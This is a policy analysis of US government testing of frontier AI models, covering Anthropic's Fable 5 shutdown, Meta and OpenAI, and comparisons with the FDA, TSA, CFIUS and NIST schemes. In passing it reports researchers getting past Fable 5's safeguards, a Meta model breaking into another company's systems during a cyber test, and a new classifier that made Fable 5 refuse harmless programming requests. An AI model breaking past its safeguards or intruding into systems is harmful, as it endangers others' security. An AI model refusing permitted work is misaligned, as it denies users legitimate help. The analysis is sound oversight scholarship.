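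Companies that want to challenge quiet pressure also need evidence of it. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, the plaintiffs accused federal officials of pressing social media companies to remove content. The Supreme Court ruled against them because they had not shown standing, the right to bring the claim. A developer that was threatened directly would have a stronger case for standing, but it would have to be willing to sue officials whose goodwill it may need for its next model.

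### The law firms' warnings and the reply

Law firms warned about pressure of this kind soon after Trump signed the June order. Ropes & Gray wrote that companies that did not join might face "informal pressure or reputational risk", especially if their competitors did. Levi and colleagues thought the scheme could become a basis for more substantial federal oversight. According to Just Security, A&O Shearman advised companies to approach agencies early so they would be well placed to become trusted partners. Taft took the order more at face value and emphasised that companies can choose whether to participate.

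Law firms make money by helping clients with regulation, so they have a reason to stress how much of it may be coming. They also wrote these warnings before the government had finished its framework. The warnings help explain how pressure could build, but they are weak evidence that it has.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* also argues that the benchmark lays the groundwork for a mandatory scheme, despite the order's disclaimer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) goes further and calls the scheme "de facto involuntary" licensing. Its author complained on June 26 that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a powerful model approved. Such uncertainty can increase *p*, because a developer that doesn't know what officials want may think it safest to agree to everything.

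The best reply is that officials will influence AI companies in any case, and written rules at least limit how they do it. Frazier and Rozenshtein made this argument on May 26, days after a phone call from David Sacks led Trump to call off the signing of the earlier draft, which already had the disclaimer. Without an order, they argued, the government would still get access to models through private channels, on terms that changed from case to case. They accepted that a voluntary scheme could become a template for a mandatory one, but thought the security benefits were worth the risk.

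A disclaimer can help a company even if no court will enforce it. An executive who gets a threatening call can quote the president's own words, and a cautious government lawyer may advise officials not to contradict them. Outsiders could also use a published process to see when officials made an exception for a friend or treated a critic more harshly, which is much harder to check when officials make private calls.

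Events since then have supported only part of this reply. The signed order kept the disclaimer, but officials continued to intervene privately. Later in June, Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 soon afterwards. The August framework also remained secret, as Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), so outsiders cannot check whether officials follow it.

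So the claim that a published process restrains officials remains untested in this case. Officials could test it by publishing the framework and promising not to hold a refusal against a company when they award contracts or decide on export controls. If companies believed the promise, *p* would fall, and those that found the tests useless would be freer to decline.

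## Have AI developers been free to decline?

By August 2026 the six leading American developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) had all accepted some form of government review. None had publicly refused, so it is unclear how the government would respond to a refusal. Meta stayed out longest and released at least one model without an agreement. Anthropic had cooperated with government testers since 2024, but in June the government forced its two newest models offline.

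### Agreements and tested models

Anthropic and OpenAI signed their first agreements in August 2024, nearly two years before the US government restricted a released AI model, so fear of such a restriction can't explain why they joined. Axios noted that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on May 5, 2026, a day after reports that the administration was considering tighter oversight, including advance clearance of new models. The companies could hardly have negotiated agreements in a day, but they may have known what officials were discussing and preferred voluntary tests to something stricter.

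An agreement allows testing but does not show that the government tested a particular model. NIST gave a total for CAISI's evaluations in May without naming the models. Most of the public evidence comes from UK AISI and the developers. For example, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions government work on that model's safeguards before launch. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) lists third-party red-teaming in its table of contents, but no government evaluation.

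| Model | Released or announced in 2026 | Government testing before release | According to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (Meta) | April | No agreement in place | New York Times, via Reuters |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 9 | US government and UK AISI attacked the safeguards | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | July 9 | US officials saw it for about a month, then more testing | OpenAI and Axios |
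| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | July 9 | None listed | Meta |
| 3.5 Flash Cyber (Google) | July 21 | US government had early access | Google |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 3 | UK AISI tested it | UK AISI |

UK AISI also tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off. OpenAI presumably had to supply that version, which suggests it was still cooperating. But the institute published its results in December, which does not show whether it ran the tests before the launch. Similarly, Google and Anthropic have agreements with CAISI, but these do not establish that the centre tested Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2 before release.

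### Meta's delay

Meta launched Muse Spark in April without having agreed to share its models with the federal government. On June 23 the New York Times reported that the administration was pressing the company to accept reviews. The request came in confidential emails, which four people described to the newspaper, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026).

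*The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Meta did not publicly confirm what the emails contained. It is unclear whether officials mentioned any consequences. They may not have needed to, because the government had put export controls on Anthropic's models only 11 days earlier. Meta told Reuters that it was working through the details and hoped "to sign the agreement soon", which suggests that it was negotiating terms and had not rejected testing in principle.

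Sixteen days later, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1. Meta judged that, without safeguards, the model could contribute substantially to a chemical or biological catastrophe, and could not rule out the same for cyberattacks. It concluded that its safeguards reduced both risks to an acceptable level. Government testers look for these dangers, so the model was an obvious candidate for a government test. CAISI may have tested it without this appearing in Meta's release report, since developers don't have to list every evaluation there.

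Officials may have been less worried about Meta because its model was weaker at hacking. In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 59.0% on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. On a harder test called ExploitGym, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 0.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 14.8%. A company with a stronger model might have had less time to negotiate.

Meta attended the White House meeting on August 4 at which officials presented the new testing framework. The companies there agreed to the framework, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. That same week, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a cyber test run by a contractor, which would have weakened any argument that its models did not need outside examination. By accepting the framework, Meta stopped being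 the only leading American developer outside any government review, though accepting it is not the same as signing the agreement Meta had mentioned in June.

Meta also signed the September accord on internal controls and outside audits. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but it did not commit Meta to government testing.

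Meta went at least two months, and perhaps four, without accepting government review. It released a model in April and apparently suffered no official penalty. This is the best evidence that a leading developer could decline review, at least for a while. But Meta gave in soon after the pressure became public, and it never said it intended to refuse permanently.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

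On June 9, two months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, its less restricted counterpart, to a few trusted partners. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards were meant to prevent ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biological capabilities.

Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI, private firms and its own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. It did not say how many of those hours were the government's or which American agency took part. It later said that CAISI had tested the original safeguards, but not when, so it is unclear whether CAISI took part in the testing before launch. Anthropic did not say that officials had approved the release.

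The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the department sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

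Anthropic strongly objected to the order but complied. It said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company believed the order was a response to a reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, which it considered narrow and minor. It argued that such a finding did not justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases by all leading developers.

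That last argument has some force, because every leading model's safeguards have weaknesses. But a weakness matters more in a model that is better at hacking, so the government could reasonably hold Fable 5 to a higher standard. Anthropic answered that the weakness had not exposed any of the model's unusual abilities. It said that in its own tests, many less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same things that had prompted the report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the shutdown kept little from attackers that they couldn't get elsewhere.

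The government gave much less explanation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported a broader concern in Washington that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries could misuse advanced models.

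A concern about foreign users would explain why the order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. A weakness in Fable 5's safeguards is not a good reason to restrict Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to begin with and went only to trusted partners. Officials who worried about foreigners using the underlying model would have wanted to restrict both versions. The same concern would explain why the government restored access to Mythos 5 first, approving it for a set of American organisations on June 26 while Fable 5 remained offline.

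Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also made Fable 5 refuse harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for other partners, including foreign ones.

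When it announced the end of the controls, Anthropic made four commitments:

- It would give government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its own technical staff to help.
- It would quickly tell the government about serious weaknesses in its safeguards and patterns of misuse, share threat reports before publication, and join the Treasury's clearinghouse.
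- It would set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It would work with the government and competitors on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic did not call the commitments a condition, and said they combined existing work with new proposals. But it made them while its most valuable product was offline by government order, so it was not in a strong position to refuse.

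### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still offline. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month, and its chief executive had discussed it at the White House in early June. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the White House's cyber and science offices were asking OpenAI on June 25 to restrict the first release to government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before launch.

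OpenAI agreed and launched the model the next day for about 20 companies. Accounts differ over how much control officials had. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that it had acted at the government's request and had "shared" the partners' participation with officials. But Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* described case-by-case approval. If officials could reject a customer, they had considerable control over the launch, even though OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary.

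OpenAI released the model more widely on July 9, after technical testing and talks between officials and its executives. The White House had "cleared" the release, according to Holmberg (2026) in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, citing Axios. The word "cleared" suggests an approval system, but it was the reporters' word, and no law required OpenAI to wait. Although the delay was a modest thirteen days, this case is closer than Anthropic's to the kind of licensing that Executive Order 14409 disavows, because officials intervened before the public could use the model.

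### The legal powers behind a request

Officials could use several powers against a developer that declined a test. None was designed for AI testing, and some would hold up better in court than others.

Export controls are the quickest to use. The Commerce Department normally publishes lists of the goods, software and technology that need an export licence. But it can also notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence, for example because a foreign military intelligence service might use it. The letter takes effect at once, without public notice. In 2022 the department used such a letter to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced AI chips to China.

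The June order appears to have been a letter of this kind, since it applied to one company and imposed a licence requirement. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, but did not identify the legal provision behind it.

The department clearly has the authority to send such letters, but whether it can apply them to a model used over the internet is less clear. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. This could explain why the order covered people living in America. But customers of a closed model receive its answers, not its weights, and the department has long told cloud companies that renting out computing power is not in itself an export.

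The government could reply that a model's answers can contain controlled technology, or that it is allowed to restrict services that support foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence. Those arguments would better justify a ban on particular users than a ban on every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign engineers.

A developer would still struggle to get a quick court ruling. The export-control statute exempts the department's decisions from most ordinary court review, so the developer would have to argue that the order violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute, and it would lose sales in the meantime. The department can therefore put great pressure on a developer even if the department's legal theory is weak. Export law does not let the department order a test, but the department can lift a restriction once the developer agrees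 to a test.

The strength of this power also depends on whether the developer can verify its customers' nationality. Because Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign, a letter about foreign nationals led to a worldwide shutdown. A company that had already verified nationality could have kept serving Americans. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to identify which employees with access to such models were foreign nationals, and to prepare for similar orders against other developers.

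The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, gives the president more direct access to information. It lets the government require reports from companies and inspect their records and property when necessary for national defence. A president could use it to revive Biden's reporting duty, and a demand for existing test results would probably have a fairly strong legal basis.

Officials would have a weaker legal case for demanding the model itself. They could argue that testing a model counts as inspecting a company's property, but a court might find that Congress meant factories and account books. The act also lets the government put its orders ahead of those from a company's other customers, so officials could try to buy priority access to a model. Neither power plainly allows them to delay a public release. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

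Supply-chain designations affect a company's sales to the government, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the department gives the power to make these designations a stronger legal basis than the June export order has, at least when a company's refusal affects how the department can use its product. Judge Lin's contrary ruling still leaves some doubt about how far the power extends.

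The designation did not stop Anthropic from releasing models to the public or end its work with other parts of the government. Anthropic says it worked closely with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies for about ten weeks as they developed the approach in the June order. A company that refused testing could lose an important customer in the same way, but it could still launch its model.

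### Coercion or a faulty product?

Critics can cite the events of June as evidence that developers cannot really refuse testing. The government took a company's best model off the market without a public explanation, and the company promised more government testing as the restriction ended. During the 18-day restriction, officials were also pressing Meta to accept reviews and asked OpenAI to limit a launch. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, later called the emerging system a "de facto licensing regime" (quoted in Nolan).

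But Anthropic had not refused to be tested. It says the government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards, and the order, like a product recall, came after a report of a weakness in a product already on sale. The government could hardly have been punishing Anthropic for staying out of the testing framework under Executive Order 14409, because Trump had signed the executive order only a week before the launch and the framework did not exist until the end of July.

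The recall reading better explains why the government acted. But the episode ended with the government securing promises of earlier access to future models, which the coercion reading explains better.

Both readings could be true, since officials may have acted out of genuine concern about a product and then used their strong position to ask for more.

For the test of a de facto mandate, the important quantity is *p*, the extra chance of a damaging government response because a developer declined:

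*p* = P(response if it declines) − P(response if it takes part).

By late June, five leading developers had testing agreements, and the government had intervened in releases by two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta had no agreement, and the government had only sent it emails. Taken literally, these figures give *p* = 0/1 − 2/5 = −0.4, which would mean that declining made a damaging response less likely.

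That estimate is unreliable because it covers only six companies, and the two whose releases the government restricted had some of the models most capable of hacking. If officials respond mainly to a model's abilities, comparing Meta with the others provides little evidence about the effect of declining. Measuring that effect would require two developers with equally capable models, where only one developer refused testing.

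Developers have to decide without such evidence, and the June order probably changed their estimates. It showed that the damage *D* could include losing a flagship product worldwide within hours. But because Anthropic had cooperated with testers, the order also gave other developers a reason to lower their estimate of *p*.

The record does not establish that testing has become mandatory in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI joined before the government had used these powers against a model, and Meta released a model without an agreement. But Meta's example provides little reassurance to a developer whose model is among the best at hacking. That developer would have to assume that the government could restrict its product quickly, with little explanation, and that a court might take months to intervene. It could probably delay a test or negotiate the terms, but openly refusing would be very risky.

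## What became of voluntary schemes in other industries?

American agencies have run voluntary schemes in other industries for decades. The oldest one that closely resembles AI testing, a consultation programme for genetically engineered crops, is still voluntary after more than 30 years, although nearly every crop developer takes part. Schemes for pipelines and foreign investment became binding for some companies, and a computer security scheme became binding on the government.

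### Genetically engineered crops

In May 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a policy on foods from new plant varieties. The FDA left developers responsible for the safety of their foods but expected them to consult it before selling anything made with the new technology, though no law required them to. The first consultation, on a tomato from the company Calgene, ended in 1994. The tomato contained a gene for antibiotic resistance, which raised safety questions that were new to the FDA.

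In 1996 the FDA set out a voluntary consultation procedure for food developers. A developer can meet officials early to find out what data they would want to see, then carries out its own safety assessment and submits a summary. If officials find no unresolved problems, they write to the developer to say that they have no questions and that it is still legally responsible for the food. The FDA therefore does not approve the product, just as CAISI does not approve AI models. But the FDA publishes an inventory of completed consultations, while CAISI's reports on American models have largely stopped.

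FDA's *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods* (2001) reports that by January 2001 the agency had completed more than 45 consultations with 11 companies and three universities. It also says the agency believed that every developer with an engineered food on the American market had consulted it first.

Giddings, in *Scientific and Food Safety Issues Statement*, told an FDA public meeting, probably in late 1999, that the agency's voluntary consultation was "de facto mandatory". He represented the Biotechnology Industry Organization, a trade group, and was defending the programme. He said that the FDA could block the sale of unsafe food, but that developers also needed its review to reassure farmers, food companies and consumers. A developer that skipped consultation would probably have lost customers even if officials had done nothing. *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods*,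 a law journal article by Cochran, adds that a completed consultation gave the developer a credential for having met the "prevailing standard of care", which could be useful if someone later sued.

The FDA nevertheless tried to make notification compulsory. It held three public meetings in late 1999 and received more than 35,000 written comments. It heard no new scientific evidence against the foods already on sale. But some people worried that companies might stop informing the agency, and others objected that the public learned of each consultation only when it was over. The FDA also expected genetic engineering to produce more complicated foods. On January 18, 2001, it proposed that developers notify it at least 120 days before selling a new engineered food.

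The FDA estimated that the rule would cost $21,411 per food (274.5 hours of paperwork at $78 an hour) for developers that would not otherwise have notified the agency. The cost was low because selling unsafe food was already illegal, so developers had to produce most of the safety data anyway.

The agency never completed the rule. In July 2008 its officials said the rule might no longer be needed because the voluntary process was working well, according to *Genetically Engineered Crops*, a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office. Some companies that bought the crops disagreed. A representative of food manufacturers told the auditors that safety assessments should be mandatory. So did a representative of the rice industry, which had lost money after unapproved engineered rice escaped from field trials.

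Accidents with engineered crops did lead to new rules, but the rules were narrower. After an incident with StarLink, corn approved only as animal feed, the Environmental Protection Agency stopped approving engineered pesticide crops for animals alone. After another incident, the Agriculture Department planned more inspections of field trials. In both cases, officials addressed the specific weakness the accident had exposed and left the FDA's consultations unchanged.

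Developers "routinely participate" in the consultations, according to the FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties*. The FDA has added other voluntary options, including early safety evaluations in 2006 and meetings on genome-edited plants in 2024. By 2008 the agency had done only seven of the early evaluations, and it had not found the resources to put them online as promised.

### Food ingredients

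Another voluntary FDA scheme has worked out differently. A 1958 law requires the agency's approval for new food additives but exempts substances that experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS). The exemption originally covered familiar ingredients such as vinegar and flour. Companies can decide for themselves that a new substance qualifies, and in 1997 the FDA proposed a procedure for them to notify it voluntarily of these decisions.

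Many companies used the procedure, and by March 2025 the FDA had filed more than 1,200 notices. But by 2011 at least 1,000 substances had entered human food without any notice, according to *From Voluntary to Mandatory*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight (Reynolds, Brossi and colleagues, 2026). These counts come from different years, so they do not give a participation rate, but many companies clearly did not use the procedure.

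On August 10, 2026, the government proposed to make the notices mandatory. The FDA cited weak safety analyses and missing information, and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had made food ingredients a political priority. No single poisoning or scandal prompted the proposal. HHS's *Secretary Kennedy Announces Landmark Food Policy Reforms* (2026) presents it as part of the president's health agenda. Comments are open until December 9, according to the FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026).

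The proposed duty is light, since a company could sell its ingredient before the FDA responded, or even before notifying it. The rule would create no new penalties, but the agency would treat a missing notice as one reason to investigate the substance sooner. For many companies, the main drawback might be that competitors and lawyers could read the notices.

The FDA may also lack the power to make the notices mandatory. Under earlier administrations it said that only Congress could do so, and Reynolds and colleagues think companies may challenge the rule in court.

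The proposal would exempt foods from notification if they have already been through the consultation programme for engineered crops, unless the FDA's records indicate that a notice is needed. It has no such exemption for private review. Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026) notes that companies would still have to notify the FDA of substances that only the flavour industry's own panel had cleared. Regulators might one day draw a similar distinction between government testing of AI models and audits by firms that AI companies choose and pay themselves.

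Under the same food law, the FDA left one voluntary scheme alone and proposed to make another binding. The most obvious difference between the two is participation. A rule on crops would have added little to the information the FDA already received, but with a rule on ingredients it would learn of substances it doesn't know about.

### Pipelines

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, is also responsible for the security of American pipelines. Congress gave it the power to issue security regulations in 2001, and a 2007 law directed it to write binding rules for pipelines if it thought them appropriate. The TSA relied on voluntary guidelines instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity*. It developed the guidelines with about 100 pipeline companies and visited sites to assess security, according to PBS's *U.S.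 pipelines ordered to increase cyber defenses after hack*.

Critics had long doubted that the TSA's voluntary programme was enough. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2021) refers to audit reports from 2018 and 2019 that found weaknesses in it. The TSA still did not issue binding cybersecurity rules.

On May 7, 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, software that locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. The company shut down its whole pipeline, which is about 5,500 miles long and can carry 2.5 million barrels of fuel a day. The shutdown lasted until May 13 and disrupted fuel supplies on the East Coast and in the Southeast, according to Power Magazine.

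The TSA issued its first binding directive on May 27, 20 days after the attack. Companies had to report serious incidents, have a cybersecurity coordinator available at all hours and compare their practices with the TSA's voluntary guidelines. A second directive in July required specific protective measures. The TSA did not publish it, citing its sensitivity, according to Nextgov's *TSA, Transportation Officials Give Insight into New Cybersecurity Mandates for Pipeline Operators* (2021).

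The directives covered only pipelines and gas facilities that the TSA considered critical. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *TSA Second Pipeline Cybersecurity Directive* (2021), many others remained under voluntary guidelines alone. The owners of critical pipelines had to pay for the new measures, and could presumably pass some of the cost on to their customers. Before the directives, drivers and businesses had suffered some of the effects of weak security when they could not buy fuel.

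### Foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for threats to national security. Until 2018, buyers and sellers could generally choose whether to notify it. But according to CFIUS, the committee could review a deal that nobody had reported, even after completion, and the president could order the buyer to undo it. Companies that notified the committee therefore paid for lawyers and accepted a delay to avoid the much larger risk of having to undo the deal later.

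Congress changed the system with a law enacted on August 13, 2018, after years of concern about Chinese investment in sensitive technology. A pilot programme that began that November required companies to report certain foreign investments in businesses that work with "critical technologies". The parties to such deals filed 21 short-form declarations in roughly the first two months. The main provisions became permanent in February 2020, according to Covington's *New CFIUS Report Offers a Glimpse* (2020).

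Most short-form declarations to CFIUS are still voluntary. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) counts 140 in 2025, of which 51, or 36%, were mandatory. CFIUS also continues to look for deals that nobody has filed. In 2020 it considered 117 of these and asked the parties to 17 of them to submit a notice, according to K2 Integrity's *CFIUS Publishes Its 2020 Annual Report*. That is about one in seven, but an ordinary unfiled deal would have been less likely to get a request, since the committee presumably looked at the more worrying ones.

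Enforcement of the mandatory filing requirement seems to have been light so far. Debevoise's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report in Context* (2025) describes two completed investigations into compliance, one of which led to a formal finding that a company had broken the requirement, and notes that many violations of CFIUS obligations do not lead to penalties.

### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also wrote a voluntary security standard that others later made compulsory for some organisations. In 2011 and 2012, Congress failed to pass a law on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. President Obama then issued an executive order in February 2013 that relied on voluntary cooperation and existing regulatory powers (Congressional Research Service, *The 2013 Cybersecurity Executive Order*, 2014). Executive Order 14409 also uses a voluntary scheme where Congress has not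 passed a law.

NIST published the Cybersecurity Framework in 2014. It was voluntary for the companies it addressed, including banks, utilities and healthcare providers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NIST Issues Cybersecurity Framework 1.0* (2014) warned that the framework could still serve as a guide to what the government would expect.

In May 2017 President Trump signed an executive order, *Strengthening the Cybersecurity of Federal Networks and Critical Infrastructure*, that made the heads of federal agencies accountable for managing cyber risk and required them to use NIST's framework immediately. The order did not apply to private companies, but American University's *Cybersecurity Executive Order Implications* advised the leaders of all organisations to adopt the framework.

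Ohio made the framework more attractive in 2018 by giving companies that follow a recognised security standard some protection against negligence claims after a data breach. Defence contractors that handle certain sensitive government information are required by their contracts to meet 110 security controls, according to PolicyRisk. This shows how a government can impose a technical standard on its suppliers through a contract, but the controls come from a different NIST document, so it does not show that the framework itself became binding on contractors.

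Taxpayers paid for federal agencies to comply. Most private companies could still ignore the framework, but those that did gave up a possible legal defence in states such as Ohio.

### The conditions compared

These five histories cannot show how often voluntary schemes become mandatory, because schemes that end in a law or major rule produce many official documents, while those that lapse are easy to overlook. A fair estimate would need a list of schemes that someone drew up before knowing how they ended. The five cases are more useful for checking which conditions were present when a scheme changed.

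| Scheme | Triggering incident | Government as buyer | Published standard | Legal power in reserve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered crops | Several, which led to other rules | No | Yes | Can remove unsafe food | Still voluntary |
| Food ingredients | No single incident | No | Yes | Can remove unapproved additives; power to require notice disputed | Mandatory notice proposed in 2026 |
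| Pipelines | Colonial, 2021 | No | Yes, but second directive withheld | Could issue binding rules from 2001 | Binding on critical pipelines |
| Foreign investment | No single incident | No | Yes, on who must file | Could review unreported deals | Mandatory for some deals |
| NIST framework | Repeated intrusions | Yes | Yes | Existing powers of regulators | Binding on federal agencies |
| AI testing | Fable 5 safeguards report, 2026 | Yes | No | Export controls and others, not designed for testing | Voluntary in law |

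Every agency had some legal power in reserve, so having that power cannot explain why the results differed. The TSA had the power to issue binding rules for nearly 20 years before using it for pipeline cybersecurity. But because it already had the power, it could act within three weeks of the Colonial attack. No American agency has an equally clear power to require tests of an AI model. A lasting requirement to submit models would probably need an act of Congress, as the mandatory filing of foreign investments did.

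An incident can quickly end a years-long argument, but it does not always lead to a mandate. The Colonial Pipeline attack led to one because it exposed the weakness critics had already complained about. The accidents with engineered crops exposed different weaknesses, and officials changed the rules on field trials and approvals. The events of June 2026 look more like the crop cases, because after Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, the government demanded changes to that product but did not impose a general duty to test.

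If criminals caused a disruption as large as the Colonial Pipeline shutdown with a model whose developer had refused testing, supporters of a mandate would therefore have a strong case. If CAISI had already tested the model, however, the case for better tests would be stronger than the case for compulsory ones.

Government money played a large part only in computer security, but people in other fields have recognised that it could make a voluntary scheme mandatory in practice. In 2007 the Agriculture Department announced a voluntary quality programme for developers of engineered crops. Several of the department's advisers feared that universities would have to join if agencies required participation for research funding. AI developers sell to the government and could face similar conditions.

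Publishing a voluntary scheme's standard makes it easier to give the scheme legal force, because officials and legislators can refer to the standard. The TSA's first directive required companies to measure themselves against guidelines they already had. President Trump's 2017 order named NIST's framework, and Ohio's legislature could reward companies for following it. No state can do the same with the August 2026 framework for AI testing, since the White House has not published it. Publication would make the scheme fairer to developers and easier for outsiders to check, but also easier to turn into law.

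The number of companies already taking part seems to matter at least as much as these four conditions. In 2008, FDA officials could argue that crops did not need a mandate because the voluntary process worked, but they could not say this about food ingredients. Officials could make a similar argument about AI as long as the six leading American developers accept review. The argument would be weaker for developers of open-weight models, which the August framework reportedly exempts, and for foreign companies with little reason to join.

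None of the four schemes that became mandatory, or may soon, has become a full approval system for a whole industry. The TSA's mandate covered only critical pipelines, Congress's covered only certain deals, and the 2017 order covered only federal agencies. The proposed rule on food ingredients is broader, but it would require only a notice. If AI testing followed this pattern, a mandate would cover only the most capable models or would require less than government approval.

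### Differences between AI and the other industries

AI changes much faster than any of the other industries did when their schemes began. Under the food ingredients proposal, companies would not have to file full notices until about September 2028, even if the FDA finished the rule at the start of 2027. That is 25 months after the proposal. In early 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber task AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that pace continued for 25 months, the length would grow by a factor of

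2<sup>25/4.7</sup> ≈ 40.

A rule that took two years to write and apply could easily be out of date by the time it took effect, though nobody knows whether the trend will last that long.

The 120 days' notice that the FDA proposed for engineered crops would also suit frontier AI models poorly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, 56 days after the wider release of GPT-5.6. Under a 120-day rule, OpenAI would have had to give notice of Astra by May 6, about two months before GPT-5.6 reached the public. The pipeline directives are a better model for speed, but the TSA wrote them in an emergency under a power it already had.

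Engineered crops also change less after testing. The FDA's 2001 proposal would not have required developers to submit another notice for a genetic change the agency had already reviewed for the same use. AI models often change after release, so a single test could not cover one for as long.

The FDA told crop developers in advance what questions to ask about toxins, allergens and nutrition. The NSA's benchmark for AI models is classified, so an AI developer may never learn exactly which abilities put its model over the threshold. The TSA's second pipeline directive is a partial precedent for secret rules, although pipeline companies had to know what it required in order to comply.

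Commercial pressure is weaker in AI as well. A crop developer could show farmers and food companies a letter from the FDA, and without one it might have struggled to sell its seeds. CAISI gives customers nothing comparable, so AI developers that take part have more reason to consider how officials would react if they declined.

The crop programme is a better comparison than NIST's framework because there are few leading AI developers. The FDA dealt with only 14 crop developers between 1994 and early 2001, whereas NIST's framework addresses whole sectors of the economy. In such a small group, officials notice whenever a company doesn't take part and can call each one directly. The government may therefore get nearly everything it wants from AI developers without a law, and the scheme could stay legally voluntary for many years.

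## Does testing favour established developers?

Testing could help established AI developers, probably more because they know the rules and customers trust them than because of what a test costs. The government's August 2026 framework reportedly covers only the most capable closed models, so most of the direct cost falls on the biggest developers. For smaller developers, rules they haven't seen are a bigger concern than that cost.

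### The same test at two firms

A round of testing costs roughly the same for any developer. The larger the firm, the smaller the share of its revenue this takes.

A delay costs a firm whatever the new model would have earned in the meantime, and that loss is hardest on a firm with one product and little cash. The table compares two imaginary developers, and all its figures are invented. Each developer spends $2 million on a round of testing and launches its model 30 days late as a result.

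| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $50 million |
| Cost of testing | $2 million | $2 million |
| Extra yearly revenue expected from the new model | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Revenue missed in 30 days | $164 million | $4.1 million |
| Total cost | $166 million | $6.1 million |
| Total as a share of annual revenue | 0.8% | 12% |

The large developer loses 27 times as much money, but the small one loses about 15 times as large a share of its revenue. If the small developer had $30 million in the bank, the test and the delay would use up a fifth of it.

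The test alone costs the small firm 400 times as large a share of its revenue as it costs the large firm. The delay costs it ten times as large a share, but only because the example assumes the small firm depends much more on its new model. If both firms expected a new model to add 10% to their revenue, the delay would cost each of them 0.8% of revenue.

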